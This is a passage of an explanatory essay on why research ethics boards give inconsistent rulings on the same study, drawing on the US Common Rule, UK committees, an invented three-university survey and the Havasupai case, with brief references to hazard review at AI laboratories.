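# Inconsistent rulings by research ethics boards: evidence, perceived arbitrariness, and lessons for AI hazard review

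## How a study at many sites is reviewed, and how rulings can differ

A review board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee (REC) in Britain. Its members read a study's protocol (the written plan and consent forms) and rule on how closely to review the study, how risky it is, what the researchers must change, and whether they may go ahead. The system grew out of concern about medical experiments, going back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the doctors who experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Boards now review surveys and interviews too. About four thousand boards operated in the United States in 2000, according to *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research* by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP).

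A multi-site study is one study that several institutions carry out under a common protocol. Each institution may submit the protocol to its own board, and the boards often rule differently on it. Since January 2020, US regulations have required a single board for the domestic part of federally backed multi-site studies, with some exceptions, but the requirement doesn't cover studies without federal backing. AI laboratories have a related problem with hazard reviews, in which a laboratory's reviewers check, before anyone publishes or shares a result, method or model, whether others could use it to cause serious harm. Two reviewers or two laboratories can disagree about the same paper.

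### Who sits on a board and what it decides

The main US rules, known as the Common Rule, appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) under *Protection of Human Subjects*. They bind research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, though many universities apply them more widely. The AAUP reported that, around 2000, roughly three in four of the largest US research institutions had chosen to require board review for all their research on people, whoever paid for it. The current text may change soon. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed clearer terminology and wider exemptions for low-risk research among the revisions it was considering.

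A US board needs at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science and one mainly outside it, and at least one must have no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study stay out of its review, and outside experts may advise but not vote. At an ordinary meeting, a majority of members must attend, including a non-scientist, and approval takes a majority of those present. On a five-member board, three people can meet and two of them can approve a study that a different three might have refused.

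To approve a study under section 46.111 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the board must find that:

- the researchers keep risks as low as sound research design allows, where possible by using procedures that participants would undergo anyway for their own care;
- the remaining risks are reasonable, given the likely benefits to participants and the importance of what the study may teach;
- the choice of participants is fair;
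- the researchers will seek informed consent from each participant or from a legal representative;
- they will document that consent, unless the board properly waives the paperwork;
- where appropriate, someone will monitor the data for signs of harm;
- where appropriate, the researchers will protect participants' privacy and keep their data confidential.

Studies of people who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children and prisoners, need extra safeguards. Nearly every item on the list depends on a word like "reasonable", "adequate" or "appropriate", and board members have to decide what that word means for each study. Boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as its effect on public policy, among the risks they weigh. Hazard reviews at AI laboratories, by contrast, are mostly about effects of that kind.

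Even the list of criteria can lawfully differ between institutions. The University of Nevada, Reno's policy *DHHS Regulations*, updated in August 2026, applies the federal criteria to federally backed research but lets the university's board adapt them for minimal-risk studies that no federal agency supports or regulates.

A board can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. It can also suspend a study that goes wrong. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has refused. Outright refusal is rare. The AAUP cited a study for the US National Institutes of Health in which boards rejected few proposals but approved fewer than 20 percent as submitted. Boards usually require changes, so two boards with the same approval rate can still treat researchers very differently.

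Under the Common Rule, a board that rejects a study must send the researcher its reasons and allow a reply. A board that requires changes must list them in writing and record its reasons in the minutes, but it need not include those reasons in its letter to the researcher.

### Three levels of review, and the meaning of minimal risk

Some research is exempt from most of the Common Rule. An anonymous survey is exempt, and so is a survey with names attached if a leak of the answers would not reasonably expose anyone to legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. If a leak could do that, the survey can still be exempt, but only after a limited review in which the board checks the privacy protections. The AAUP found that boards usually ask researchers for documents to verify that a study is exempt.

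In expedited review, the board's chair, or one or more experienced members whom the chair picks, decides without a meeting. A study qualifies if its type of research is on a list that HHS publishes, unless the reviewer judges that the study carries more than minimal risk. Expedited reviewers have all the board's powers except that they cannot refuse a study, which only the full board can do at a convened meeting. The full board reviews all studies that are neither exempt nor eligible for expedited review.

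Much therefore depends on whether a board rates a study's risk as minimal. Risk is minimal when the harm or discomfort that researchers expect is no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A higher rating sends the study to the full board, which must normally review it again at least once a year. The rating also affects consent. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, a board may waive informed consent only if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the study would be impracticable without the waiver.

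Researchers have had little help predicting the rating. *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, reports what panel staff found on the review board websites of 47 large research universities in the winter of 2002–2003. None of the websites offered guidance on minimal risk beyond the federal definition. Nine percent of the universities appeared to allow no exemptions, and 13 percent no expedited review. The check covered only what universities had posted online, and it predates the current text of the Common Rule, but it suggests that some universities did not use all three levels of review.

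### Verdicts in the United Kingdom

British research ethics committees share a common structure. In England, the Health Research Authority (HRA) runs them, and it coordinated 67 committees when *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) described the system. Each committee had up to eighteen members, a mix of professionals and lay people, and met monthly to review about six studies in four hours. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), any committee in the UK service may generally review a study, and a study that needs review cannot start without a favourable opinion.

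So a British researcher normally applies to one committee, not one per hospital. Differences in rulings appear when similar studies go to different committees, or when someone deliberately sends the same study to many, as the HRA does in test exercises.

A favourable opinion from the committee clears the study on ethical grounds, sometimes with added conditions. A provisional opinion puts off the decision until the researchers have answered the committee's questions or made the changes it wants. An unfavourable opinion is a refusal with detailed reasons. The researchers can then revise and apply again, to the same committee or a new one, or they can appeal, in which case a different committee reviews the original application. For drug trials, a committee can give an unfavourable opinion only after it has seen the response to its questions. Studies that raise no material ethical issues can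 go through a quicker track, proportionate review, in which a sub-committee either reaches a final opinion or gives "no opinion" and passes the study on for full review.

As in the United States, the first decision is seldom a simple approval or rejection. The University of St Andrews tells its researchers in *Review outcomes* to expect a provisional opinion or a favourable one with conditions.

### One survey at three universities

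In an invented example, a research team wants to send a twenty-minute online questionnaire to adult students at three American universities, Ashby, Brant and Corley. The questionnaire asks about drinking, debt and mood, and includes one question about suicidal thoughts. The team keeps email addresses so it can write to the students again after six months. The study has no federal funding, so nothing requires it to use a single board. Each university has chosen to apply the Common Rule to all its research. The team sends the same protocol to all three boards.

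| | Ashby | Brant | Corley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of review | Exempt, after a limited privacy check | Expedited, by the chair | Full board |
| Risk rating | Minimal | Minimal | More than minimal |
| Required changes | None | Remove the question on suicidal thoughts; collect signatures on paper | None, since the board refuses the study |
| Verdict | Go ahead | Approved once the team makes the changes | Disapproved |
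| Reasons | Data are secure | For the question: no counsellor is on call at weekends. For the signatures: none recorded | The question may distress students |

The level of review determines who reads the protocol and how long the team waits. It also limits the possible verdicts. Brant's chair, working alone, could not have refused the study. The level depends on the risk rating, so once Corley's reviewers judged the risk to be more than minimal, the study could not take the quicker route.

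Changes required by a board can alter the science. If the team drops the question at Brant and keeps it at Ashby, the two sites are no longer running the same study or collecting the same data. Real boards have disagreed even on whether consent should be written. The National Academies summary includes Robert Cleary's 1987 survey of political science departments, in which one university's board wanted written consent in advance for surveys and another specified spoken consent. An older study in the same collection, by Bradford Gray and colleagues, covered boards at 61 institutions in the mid-1970s. Fourteen percent of the boards modified every study they reviewed, while 22 percent modified no more than a third. Those boards were reviewing different studies, though, so the gap may be due as much to what researchers submitted as to how strict each board was.

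Verdicts are the easiest part of a ruling to count, but they can hide differences between boards. Ashby and Brant both end in approval, but Brant has approved a different study. Brant and Corley object to the same question for different reasons, which a reader of their letters might miss. If the team paid for a weekend counsellor, that would resolve Brant's objection but not Corley's. Trace and Kolstoe conclude from earlier research that committees are fairly consistent in their final opinions but often inconsistent in their reasons.

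### Variation, inconsistency and arbitrariness

Variation means any difference between rulings on the same protocol, whatever its cause. For example, Brant wants the question on suicidal thoughts removed and Ashby does not. This difference has a good explanation. Ashby has a counsellor on call at weekends and Brant does not, so a student who reports suicidal thoughts on a Saturday would have less support at Brant.

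Inconsistency is variation that no relevant difference between the sites explains. Suppose Corley has the same weekend counselling as Ashby, similar students, and the same state law, but Ashby rates the survey as minimal risk and Corley does not. These rulings are inconsistent, but neither board is necessarily at fault. Both may have read the definition of minimal risk carefully and disagreed about how much distress an ordinary day brings.

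A ruling is arbitrary when it rests only on things that neither the rules nor the stated reasons make relevant. Brant's demand for paper signatures is an example. The chair, who took the file that week, always asks for them, while the deputy, who takes the files in other weeks, never does. Brant has no policy on signatures, and the chair gave no reason. If the protocol had arrived a week later, the team could have used a tick-box. A ruling can be arbitrary even if no other board has reviewed the study, and two boards' rulings can be inconsistent without either being arbitrary.

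Perceived arbitrariness is the belief among researchers that rulings do not follow principle, whether or not the belief is true. Brant's letter lists two changes without giving a reason for either. The lead researcher, who knows that Ashby asked for no changes, concludes that both are whims. The researcher is right about the signatures but wrong about the question, because Brant's files contain a reason for that change. The researcher will still distrust the board when next applying to it.

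Ashby and Corley ruled differently, and people disagree about whether something has gone wrong. On one view, at least one board has made a mistake, because the students face the same risk and should get the same protection, and the researchers submitted the same study and should get the same answer. On another view, careful people disagree about risk and respect, so a system that relies on the judgment of local committees will and should produce different rulings. People who hold a third view want shared rules and stated reasons but don't insist on matching outcomes. They would be more troubled by Brant's unexplained signatures than by Corley's explained refusal. This view includes what Trace and Kolstoe call code-consistency, which means that rulings agree with a published code. Trace and Kolstoe think this is easier to achieve than agreement on deeper ethical questions but insufficient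 alone, because new research keeps raising problems that committees have to work through for themselves. The disagreement is partly about values and partly about facts: how often boards disagree over the same protocol, whether local conditions or chance explain it, whether researchers lose faith in review as a result, and whether any reform has narrowed the gap.

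## The case for giving the same study the same ruling

The view that Ashby or Corley must have made a mistake rests on an argument whose parts turn up in the work of lawyers, bioethicists and research funders. Few of them set it out whole, and several accept only some of it. Put together, it runs:

1. Boards should treat like cases alike, and one protocol at several sites is a like case.
2. Every participant has a claim to the same protection, whichever site enrols them.
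3. Researchers can follow only those rules whose application they can predict.
4. When boards differ and nobody can explain why, something other than principle has decided.

Boards should therefore give the same study the same ruling. The legal scholar Edward Dove defends the US single-board requirement on similar grounds in *Requiring a Single IRB for Cooperative Research in the Revised Common Rule* (2019). Dove argues that review by a separate board at each site duplicated work and led to inconsistent outcomes, apparently without giving participants extra protection. However, Dove also cites an analysis by Holly Taylor and colleagues, who found that 60 percent of those who commented on the proposed requirement opposed it.

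### One protocol as a like case

In 1979 a US national commission set out the ethical principles behind the federal rules in the Belmont Report. Under the heading of justice, it wrote that "equals ought to be treated equally", and then asked who counts as equal. The commission was discussing how to share the benefits and burdens of research among people, but the principle is easy to apply to boards. Ashby's reviewers and Corley's read the same twenty-minute questionnaire and applied the same definition of minimal risk. If one board found the risk minimal and the other did not, the difference seems to come from the boards.

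The obvious objection is that a board rules on a study at a particular site, and sites differ. In 2015 the US health secretary's advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP, opposed a plan by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to require single boards in the multi-site studies it funds. SACHRP's *Recommendations Regarding the Draft NIH Policy* lists differences between sites, including state laws on the age of majority and on who may consent for someone else, cultural norms, the research team's experience, and whether the institution compensates people injured in a study. Margaret Moon points out in her essay in Moon and Khin-Maung-Gyi's *The History and Role of Institutional Review Boards* (2009) that a local board may also know things about a researcher that an outsider would not, such as a poor record in the clinic.

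*Variation in Ethics Review of Multi-Site Research Initiatives* (Caulfield, Ries and Barr, 2011) quotes an earlier Canadian definition of minimal risk that compared a study's risks with those in the participant's own everyday life. Taken literally, that definition could make the same question minimal risk for one group of students and more than minimal risk for another.

Supporters of uniform rulings reply that a board can separate the shared protocol from the local circumstances. The US National Cancer Institute tried this with a central board that began reviewing its large adult treatment trials in 2001. According to *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (Christian, Goldberg, Killen and colleagues, 2002), the central board ruled on the protocol, and each local board then decided whether anything about its own site needed attention. A local board could add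 restrictions or substitute local wording, but it could not delete or change the substance of what the central board had approved.

A shared ruling can also be conditional. A single board could allow the question on suicidal thoughts at any university with a counsellor on call at weekends. Under that ruling, Ashby would keep the question and Brant would lose it until it hired someone. This answers much of the objection about local differences, though somebody still has to decide which differences count. SACHRP expected that a single board might reduce differences between sites, some of which it called "arbitrary" and others "principled".

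Single-board review is also not enough to ensure that like cases are treated alike. Suppose a second, unconnected team writes an almost identical survey and sends it to a different single board, which refuses it. Each study has received one ruling across all its sites, but two similar studies have been treated differently. Anyone who relies on the like-cases maxim should also want boards to agree with one another across studies.

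### Equal protection for participants

The second part of the argument concerns participants. Shamoo and Schwartz (2008), in *Universal and Uniform Protections of Human Subjects in Research*, begin with the widely shared belief that all human beings have equal moral worth. On that view, a student's claim to protection can't depend on which university sent the questionnaire. Trace and Kolstoe, among others, worry that inconsistent review leads to unequal treatment of participants. Caulfield and colleagues find a consensus in the literature that boards should minimize unjustifiable variation, partly for this reason.

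Unequal protection can mean that some people are protected too much, as well as too little. The philosophers Ryan Spellecy and Thomas May argue in *More Than Cheating* (2012) that a board which refuses or delays a study in the name of safety takes a decision away from people who might have wanted to take part. By that reasoning, Corley's students have also lost something, because they could not choose whether to answer the survey and Ashby's students could.

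Some of the inequality comes from state law rather than from boards. *Equal Rights and Protections in Human Subjects Research* (Wolf and Beskow, 2025) reports that participants in the same multi-state study may have different rights and protections, and calls on Congress to pass protections that apply to everyone. A single board couldn't close that gap without new legislation, because it would have to apply each state's law to the participants in that state.

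A more awkward difficulty is that protecting participants equally sometimes requires different rulings. SACHRP noted that some research teams need closer oversight because they have less experience. If a board imposed the same monitoring on a veteran team and a novice one, the novices' participants would be less safe. Supporters of identical rulings can reasonably propose a common minimum that sites may add to, but that is weaker than the claim that the same study should get the same ruling.

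Supporters add that repeated review can weaken the protection of participants by using up reviewers' time. Christian and colleagues estimated that local boards carried out at least 16,000 reviews a year of the Cancer Institute's phase 3 trials, the large late-stage comparisons of treatments. They also cited a 1998 evaluation for the NIH, which found that boards with heavy caseloads discussed each new protocol for an average of three minutes, compared with 21 minutes at boards with light caseloads. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, Jerry Menikoff, as director of the federal Office for Human Research Protections, also thought that duplicate reviews bring few benefits and may leave participants less well protected. The three-minute figure is old and shows only that busy boards were rushed. It doesn't show whether they would use any time saved to oversee local research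 more closely.

### Rules that researchers can predict

Spellecy and May examine cheating by researchers. Surveys had found that clinical researchers commonly left out information or lied to get studies through review, and some researchers went "IRB shopping", submitting a protocol to one board after another until one approved it. In one case they cite, researchers withdrew a multi-site trial from an institution that was about to reject it, so that they would not have to tell the other boards about a rejection. Spellecy and May do not excuse this behaviour, but they ask whether so much evasion might also point to a fault in the system, specifically a loss of normative legitimacy. Roughly, rules have normative legitimacy when the people under them have good reason to accept their authority and not merely to fear the penalties.

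Their argument draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Its uncontroversial part is that nobody can obey a rule that is contradictory or that they have no way of knowing. A rule-making system that fails to communicate its requirements therefore has a defect, which Hart called a pathology, however good its rules are. The controversial part ties legitimacy to acceptance and treats compliance as evidence of acceptance. If most researchers came to ignore the rules because they were too burdensome, the system would lose some of its authority for that reason alone. A critic can object that people also evade good rules that cost them money.

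Spellecy and May also borrow from Hart the idea that officials must apply rules consistently through a known process. (They link this to Hart's "rules of recognition", but for Hart those identify which rules are law, and separate rules of adjudication govern how officials settle breaches.) They find US research rules too detailed in some places and too vague in others. Research that regularly enrols prisoners must fit one of four narrow categories and sometimes needs the health secretary's approval. For adults who cannot make their own decisions, the regulations require "additional safeguards" without specifying them or defining the group. One board may want a relative's signature and another an independent witness, so researchers with sites under both cannot write a protocol that they know will pass.

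Taken alone, the argument doesn't support identical rulings. If Brant always demanded paper signatures and announced this on its website, researchers could predict the demand even though Ashby never made it. Hart's point is an objection to Brant's actual practice, in which the outcome depends on whether the chair or the deputy picks up the file. Spellecy and May accept this limit. They expect some variation between boards because of state law, institutional policy and local opinion on ethical questions, but they object to decisions that look arbitrary or unclear and that nobody explains. Moon, who defends local boards, similarly writes that better definitions of risk would make reviews "seem less capricious and unpredictable".

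The argument regains some force when a study needs the same procedure everywhere. Even if a team could predict exactly what each of ten boards would require, it might be impossible to satisfy them all. If Brant insists on removing the question about suicidal thoughts, and another board approves the study only because of what that question could teach, no single protocol will satisfy both. The team must then run different versions at different sites or drop a site. Running different versions, as Caulfield and colleagues point out, defeats the purpose of repeating one study in many places. Dropping sites can make the findings harder to generalise. Citing studies at veterans' hospitals, the American Public Health Association's *Changing the Common Rule to Facilitate Multisite Research and Establish an Appeals Process* (2014) describes protocol changes that had this effect because they reduced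 the number and variety of hospitals and patients, even though they kept the study internally sound.

### Inferring arbitrariness from a difference

If the rules settled the answer, two boards applying them to the same facts would agree. Boards disagree, so something other than the rules settled the answer. Spellecy and May suggest one possible cause, that the same board may read the regulations differently from one meeting to the next depending on who attends.

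Most of this reasoning is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. A difference that a researcher cannot explain may still have an explanation, as Brant's objection to the question on suicidal thoughts did. Both boards may also have followed principles even when the rules don't settle a case. The Belmont commissioners warned that their principles would not always resolve a particular problem "beyond dispute". The Canadian policy that Caulfield and colleagues quote likewise states that principles can conflict and leave a board with hard choices between values. Ashby's reviewers may have given more weight to students' freedom to decide what they answer, and Corley's to the distress of the few whom the question upsets, so each could write a page of sound reasons for its ruling.

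A supporter of uniform rulings can accept that both boards reasoned well and still object. A student at Corley gets one weighing of values and a student at Ashby gets the other, though neither has done anything to deserve the difference. From the student's point of view, the ruling is a matter of luck. This is a good reply, but it now relies on equal protection rather than on the claim that either board acted arbitrarily.

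Administrators use the same inference more cautiously. In Relias Media's *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions*, Hedrick of Ohio State University, which runs several boards, says that when one board approves a study without questions and another wants many changes, staff ask whether the first is letting through research that is too risky. They treat the difference as a reason to look at both files, and it may turn out to be harmless.

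### Agreement on a wrong ruling

All four parts of the argument treat agreement as valuable, but boards can agree on a bad ruling. Spellecy and May supply an example, though they use it for another purpose. Researchers once widely left children and pregnant women out of studies, partly because of review boards. As a result, doctors today give children many medicines that nobody has tested on them. The boards that favoured exclusion may have been quite consistent with one another.

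Boards can also reach agreement by oversimplifying their decisions. Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan argue in *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019) that a board can guarantee consistency by following a fixed procedure, like an algorithm, but only by leaving out many factors that matter morally. For example, three boards would always agree on surveys that mention suicide if they all refused every one.

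Supporters can reply that disagreement still reveals error if each case has one right answer. Suppose that forty boards review a study, and thirty approve it while ten refuse. Then at least ten boards are wrong. If all forty approve, either none are wrong or all of them are. So consistency is necessary for every board to be right, but does not guarantee it. If a case has more than one acceptable answer, a split no longer shows that any board is wrong.

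When a single board rules for every site, its mistakes affect all of them. If a study runs at twenty sites and each board independently has a one-in-ten chance of ruling wrongly on it, twenty separate boards will give a wrong ruling at two sites on average, and the chance that all twenty rule correctly is about 12 percent. With one board for all the sites, the average is still two, but there is a 90 percent chance that every site gets the right ruling and a 10 percent chance that every site gets the wrong one. Centralising therefore makes errors occur together without changing their expected number. It reduces errors only if the single board judges better than the boards it replaces.

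Christian and colleagues believed that theirs would. The Cancer Institute's board had sixteen members with expertise in cancer, took on only two or three new protocols a month, and could put questions directly to the person leading the study, which local boards rarely could. The NIH also argued that a single board removes "the problem of distributed accountability", as quoted in Relias Media's *Single IRB NIH guidance may leave more questions than answers*. With twenty boards, each can assume that another has checked the difficult part. Separate boards also work from the same regulations and often the same documents, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and having many boards gives less protection than it would if they were.

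Some of the worry remains. Christian and colleagues admitted that their board, as the last committee to pass each of these trials, had "unprecedented power and authority". Caulfield and colleagues, who favour more central review, concede that several reviews can find ethical problems that one would miss. A single board also leaves no second ruling to compare with the first, and such comparisons make people like Hedrick open the files. The Cancer Institute's pilot kept a check by letting each local board choose a full review instead of a quick one based on the central board's work. By March 2002 local boards had chosen the full review 25 times and the quick one 15 times, and every full review repeated work that the central board was meant to spare them.

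## The case for accepting different rulings

Defenders of varied rulings think that local boards see things that cancer specialists elsewhere cannot, so a board that repeated the Cancer Institute's review was not necessarily wasting its time. Many of them add that two boards could see exactly the same things and still properly disagree. These claims need separate defences. If sites really differ, those differences explain some of what looks like inconsistency. The second claim would mean that some rulings are truly inconsistent without anyone being at fault, because careful people can weigh the same facts differently.

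Sarah Edwards, Richard Ashcroft and Simon Kirchin made both claims in their 2004 paper, *Research Ethics Committees: Differences and Moral Judgement*. They argued that rulings may differ to suit different populations (the justice argument) and that committees have no access to a single moral truth that their rulings should match (the moral pluralism argument).

### Different sites, different risks

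How much harm a study causes depends on its protocol, but also on who the participants are and what care they can get. Suppose a trial drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in a thousand. A city hospital with intensive care saves 95 percent of those patients, and a rural clinic saves half. A participant's risk of dying from the drug is then one in 20,000 at the hospital and one in 2,000 at the clinic. A board that approved the trial at the hospital and refused it at the clinic would be applying the same standard to both.

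Harm also depends on what people value. In Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*, Griffen Allen compares a board that mainly serves active-duty soldiers with one that mainly serves elderly patients. The boards might reasonably rate the loss of strenuous exercise differently, because it would disrupt the soldiers' lives more.

Boards could rule alike and let each soldier decide whether to accept the risk to exercise, provided the consent form mentions it. This works when whoever writes the form knows what will matter to the people reading it, and it assumes that people give consent in the same way everywhere. Dorcas Kamuya, in a 2012 discussion on the website of The Global Health Network, thought that boards should agree on fundamentals such as voluntary, individual consent but could differ on how to achieve them. Researchers may first need to explain the study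 to the wider community in some places, but can go straight to the participant in others.

### The Havasupai blood samples

Allen also warns that rating risk uniformly could repeat the problems of the Havasupai research. The Havasupai are a Native American people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' opinion in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, in 1989 to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her the tribe probably wouldn't be interested.

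In the early 1990s the researchers drew blood from more than 200 people. They soon concluded that genetics did not explain the diabetes. Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere nevertheless kept using the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to North America. The Havasupai believe that their people originated in the Grand Canyon.

The tribe learned of this in 2003, banished the university's staff from its reservation, and later sued. The form that many donors had signed gave the purpose as studying "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", and Markow maintained that this covered any disease or behavioural problem. Drabiak-Syed (2010), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, concludes that donors probably heard mostly, and perhaps only, about diabetes. From 1991 one of the researchers collected only spoken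 consent, and only for diabetes research. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* points out that a form is evidence of what people agreed to, not the whole agreement.

No trial settled who was right. A federal judge dismissed the claim about informed consent because the donors had agreed to have their blood drawn. The Arizona appeals court revived the lawsuits in 2008 on a point about legal notice. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, as Mello and Wolf (2010) report in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*.

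The Havasupai case is good evidence that one protocol can carry different risks for different people. A later paper on migration contradicted the tribe's account of who they are, but it would have bothered few students in Phoenix if the blood had come from them. Findings about schizophrenia and inbreeding could stigmatise the whole tribe, including people who gave no blood, and Drabiak-Syed argues that US law fails to recognise such harm to a group. Consent forms can't solve this problem either, because no donor can accept a risk on behalf of everyone else.

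The Havasupai case is weaker evidence for leaving rulings to local boards. The board that reviewed the research was local, at the researchers' own university. By Drabiak-Syed's account, the first Havasupai project it approved was the schizophrenia study. The board also didn't see much of what went wrong. Researchers began collecting blood a summer before the approval, and samples that still identified their donors went to other laboratories, although a form filed with the board allowed the release of data only, without identifiers.

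That board was close to the researchers but far from the participants. The tribe lacked a reviewer of its own, which some Indigenous peoples now have. *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples*, which draws on 42 interviews with tribal leaders, researchers, members of tribal review boards and others, describes Indigenous peoples increasingly overseeing genomic research on their own citizens. A single national board could work alongside such reviewers, whereas a separate board at every university would not necessarily include anyone who knew what the blood meant to the tribe.

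### When a difference is really local

Any board can defend a ruling after the fact by saying that its community is different. Suppose Brant's chair defends the demand for paper signatures by saying that Brant's students care a lot about formality. The deputy serves the same students and never asks for signatures, so the students' values can't explain the demand. Brant's objection to the question on suicidal thoughts holds up better because it rests on a fact anyone can check, the lack of a weekend counsellor. A board that claims a local reason should be able to name the local fact and say how a change in it would change the ruling.

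The evidence suggests that many differences would fail that test. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared rulings on 18 applications, each reviewed by three committees within a single English health authority, and found that the committees disagreed on seven. The committees serve much the same population under the same health service, so local differences can hardly explain that much disagreement.

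A related British study, *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007), looked at the 54 letters that three committees sent about 18 applications. Informed consent came up most often and community considerations least. Committee members may think about their community without writing about it, but if local knowledge were the main thing each committee added, it would probably appear more often in the letters. The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman, who interviewed people on US boards, called it a "myth" that community differences explain the variation.

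Even people who want to keep local boards sometimes give little weight to the argument for different rulings. Sisira Siribaddana, replying from Sri Lanka in the discussion on The Global Health Network, wanted independent boards to survive, mainly because small universities would otherwise lose their capacity for research and ethics. But Siribaddana also thought that a protocol approved by one board should pass easily elsewhere unless a regional issue arose, and considered such an issue "very unlikely". On that view, local boards are worth having because they train their members, and their rulings would seldom need to differ.

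### Careful people and the same facts

Suppose there were no local differences between Ashby and Corley, and their reviewers agreed on a forecast. Four of every thousand students who answer the question on suicidal thoughts will be distressed for an evening, and the answers will help universities decide how many counsellors to hire. The reviewers would still have to decide whether that knowledge is worth the distress. The federal rules require risks to be "reasonable" but provide no method for weighing distress against knowledge.

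Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures them both, and this idea supports the pluralism of Edwards and colleagues. If distress and knowledge have no common unit, Ashby can approve the question and Corley can refuse it without either being mistaken. Ordering every board to adopt the same moral theory would not end the disagreement, because two reviewers who judge a study purely by its consequences can still expect different consequences. A poll of all boards would show the majority view, which might be wrong.

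Accepting different rulings doesn't mean accepting every ruling, because a question can have wrong answers even when it has no single right one. English courts use a similar idea when they review the decisions of public bodies. Under the Wednesbury principle, named after a 1947 case, a court will strike down a decision as unreasonable only if no reasonable authority could have made it. If the principle were applied to review boards, there would be some studies that every reasonable board would approve and some that every reasonable board would refuse, and reasonable boards could disagree about the rest.

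This makes the argument testable. If reasonable disagreement explains the variation, boards should agree on easy studies and split on hard ones, and each board should rule the same way on identical studies. If Corley refuses the survey in March and approves an identical one in June, with no change in its policy or information, its values cannot explain the reversal. A split over a routine anonymous questionnaire, or a reversal like Corley's, points to carelessness or chance.

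Allen also argues that people accept disagreement among a board's members, and think it improves the discussion, so they should accept disagreement between boards too. The comparison is only partly convincing. Corley's members hear one another's arguments and vote on a single ruling, but Ashby's reviewers never hear those arguments, and the two boards never vote together. Disagreement between boards can improve their thinking only if they learn of it, which is why Allen wants boards to routinely review one another's decisions and open them to public comment.

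### Variation that these writers reject

None of these writers defends all variation. Edwards and colleagues object to differences that come from irrationality, carelessness or conflicting interests. Allen objects to differences that arise because board members misunderstand the Common Rule or do not know what it requires. If a reviewer at one university doesn't know that an anonymous survey can be exempt and sends it to the full board, the researchers face a needless delay because the reviewer lacks training, not because the university has a distinctive view of risk. Ignorance of the rules can also leave participants with less protection than the rules require.

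Conflicts of interest worry Allen more, because they push rulings towards approval. A board may underrate risk because it, or its institution, gains from approving studies. Researchers under pressure to publish will look for such boards, and Allen fears that a market for lenient review could develop. Reasonable disagreement would make some boards stricter than average and others laxer, so it can't justify a board that is always laxer when money is involved.

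The remaining complaint is that boards don't share their reasons. Allen describes boards as "small islands of moral deliberation" whose differences look arbitrary to anyone who wasn't in the room. The researcher sees a letter, while the arguments stay in the minutes or in members' heads. Brant didn't explain its decisions, so its sound objection to the question looked arbitrary. Its demand for signatures really was arbitrary, but nobody could challenge the reasoning because the chair never gave any.

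The 2007 study of committee letters makes a compatible point, that people too readily treat inconsistency as a sign of incompetence and caprice. *Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees*, a recent review of the literature, recommends that a committee facing a real conflict of principles record how it weighed them. In Corley's case, the committee would have recorded that it gave more weight to the distress of a few students than to the value of the answers, and why. A researcher could then dispute that judgment, or move the question to the end of the survey and resubmit.

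### Two contrary orders

McGuinness (2008), in *Research ethics committees*, argues that inconsistent outcomes are not a sign of failure and that fair procedure matters most. That is a fair way to judge a committee, but knowing that both boards reasoned well does not help a researcher who has received contrary orders from them.

The difficulty affects the two arguments unequally. When sites differ in their risks, there is a reason to let different rulings stand. The trial should run at the hospital but not at the clinic, and the researcher can at least see why. When the sites are alike and the boards merely weigh things differently, the argument shows that neither board deserves blame, but not that both rulings should take effect. Appeal judges often split three to two on questions where both sides have good arguments, and the court still issues one judgment. A single board for a multi-site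 study could work the same way, with members who disagree reasonably and then vote.

One can still argue for letting both rulings stand. If Ashby asks the question and Corley does not, Ashby's six-month follow-up will show how many students the question upset, and Corley can reconsider with better evidence. But this works only if someone at Ashby measures the distress and tells Corley.

Tolerance of disagreement also weakens the objection to IRB shopping. If approval and refusal are equally legitimate, it is hard to explain what is wrong with trying a more lenient board. But if every team did this, participants would get only the protection of the most lenient board each team could find, however carefully the other boards had reasoned. Suppose each board independently has a 30 percent chance of approving a doubtful study. A team that can try five boards then has an 83 percent chance of getting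 at least one approval. Boards that expect to disagree therefore need to know about one another's refusals, and the reasons for them, before they rule.

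## The case for shared rules and stated reasons rather than identical outcomes

Boards can learn from one another's refusals only if they write down their reasons and apply rules that other boards recognise. Some writers require only this of boards, and accept that two careful boards will sometimes rule differently. They disagree about how much the rules should settle in advance.

### Boards that only apply a code

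Moore and Donnelly (2018), in *The job of 'ethics committees'*, would leave boards the least freedom. An authority could ask a board to check whether a study fits a published code, or to judge whether the study is ethically acceptable. The answers can conflict, because a code may prohibit an ethical study or permit an unethical one. Moore and Donnelly argue that boards should check only whether studies fit the code. Boards would then need members who know the code rather than experts in ethics, and they would drop the word "ethics" from their names.

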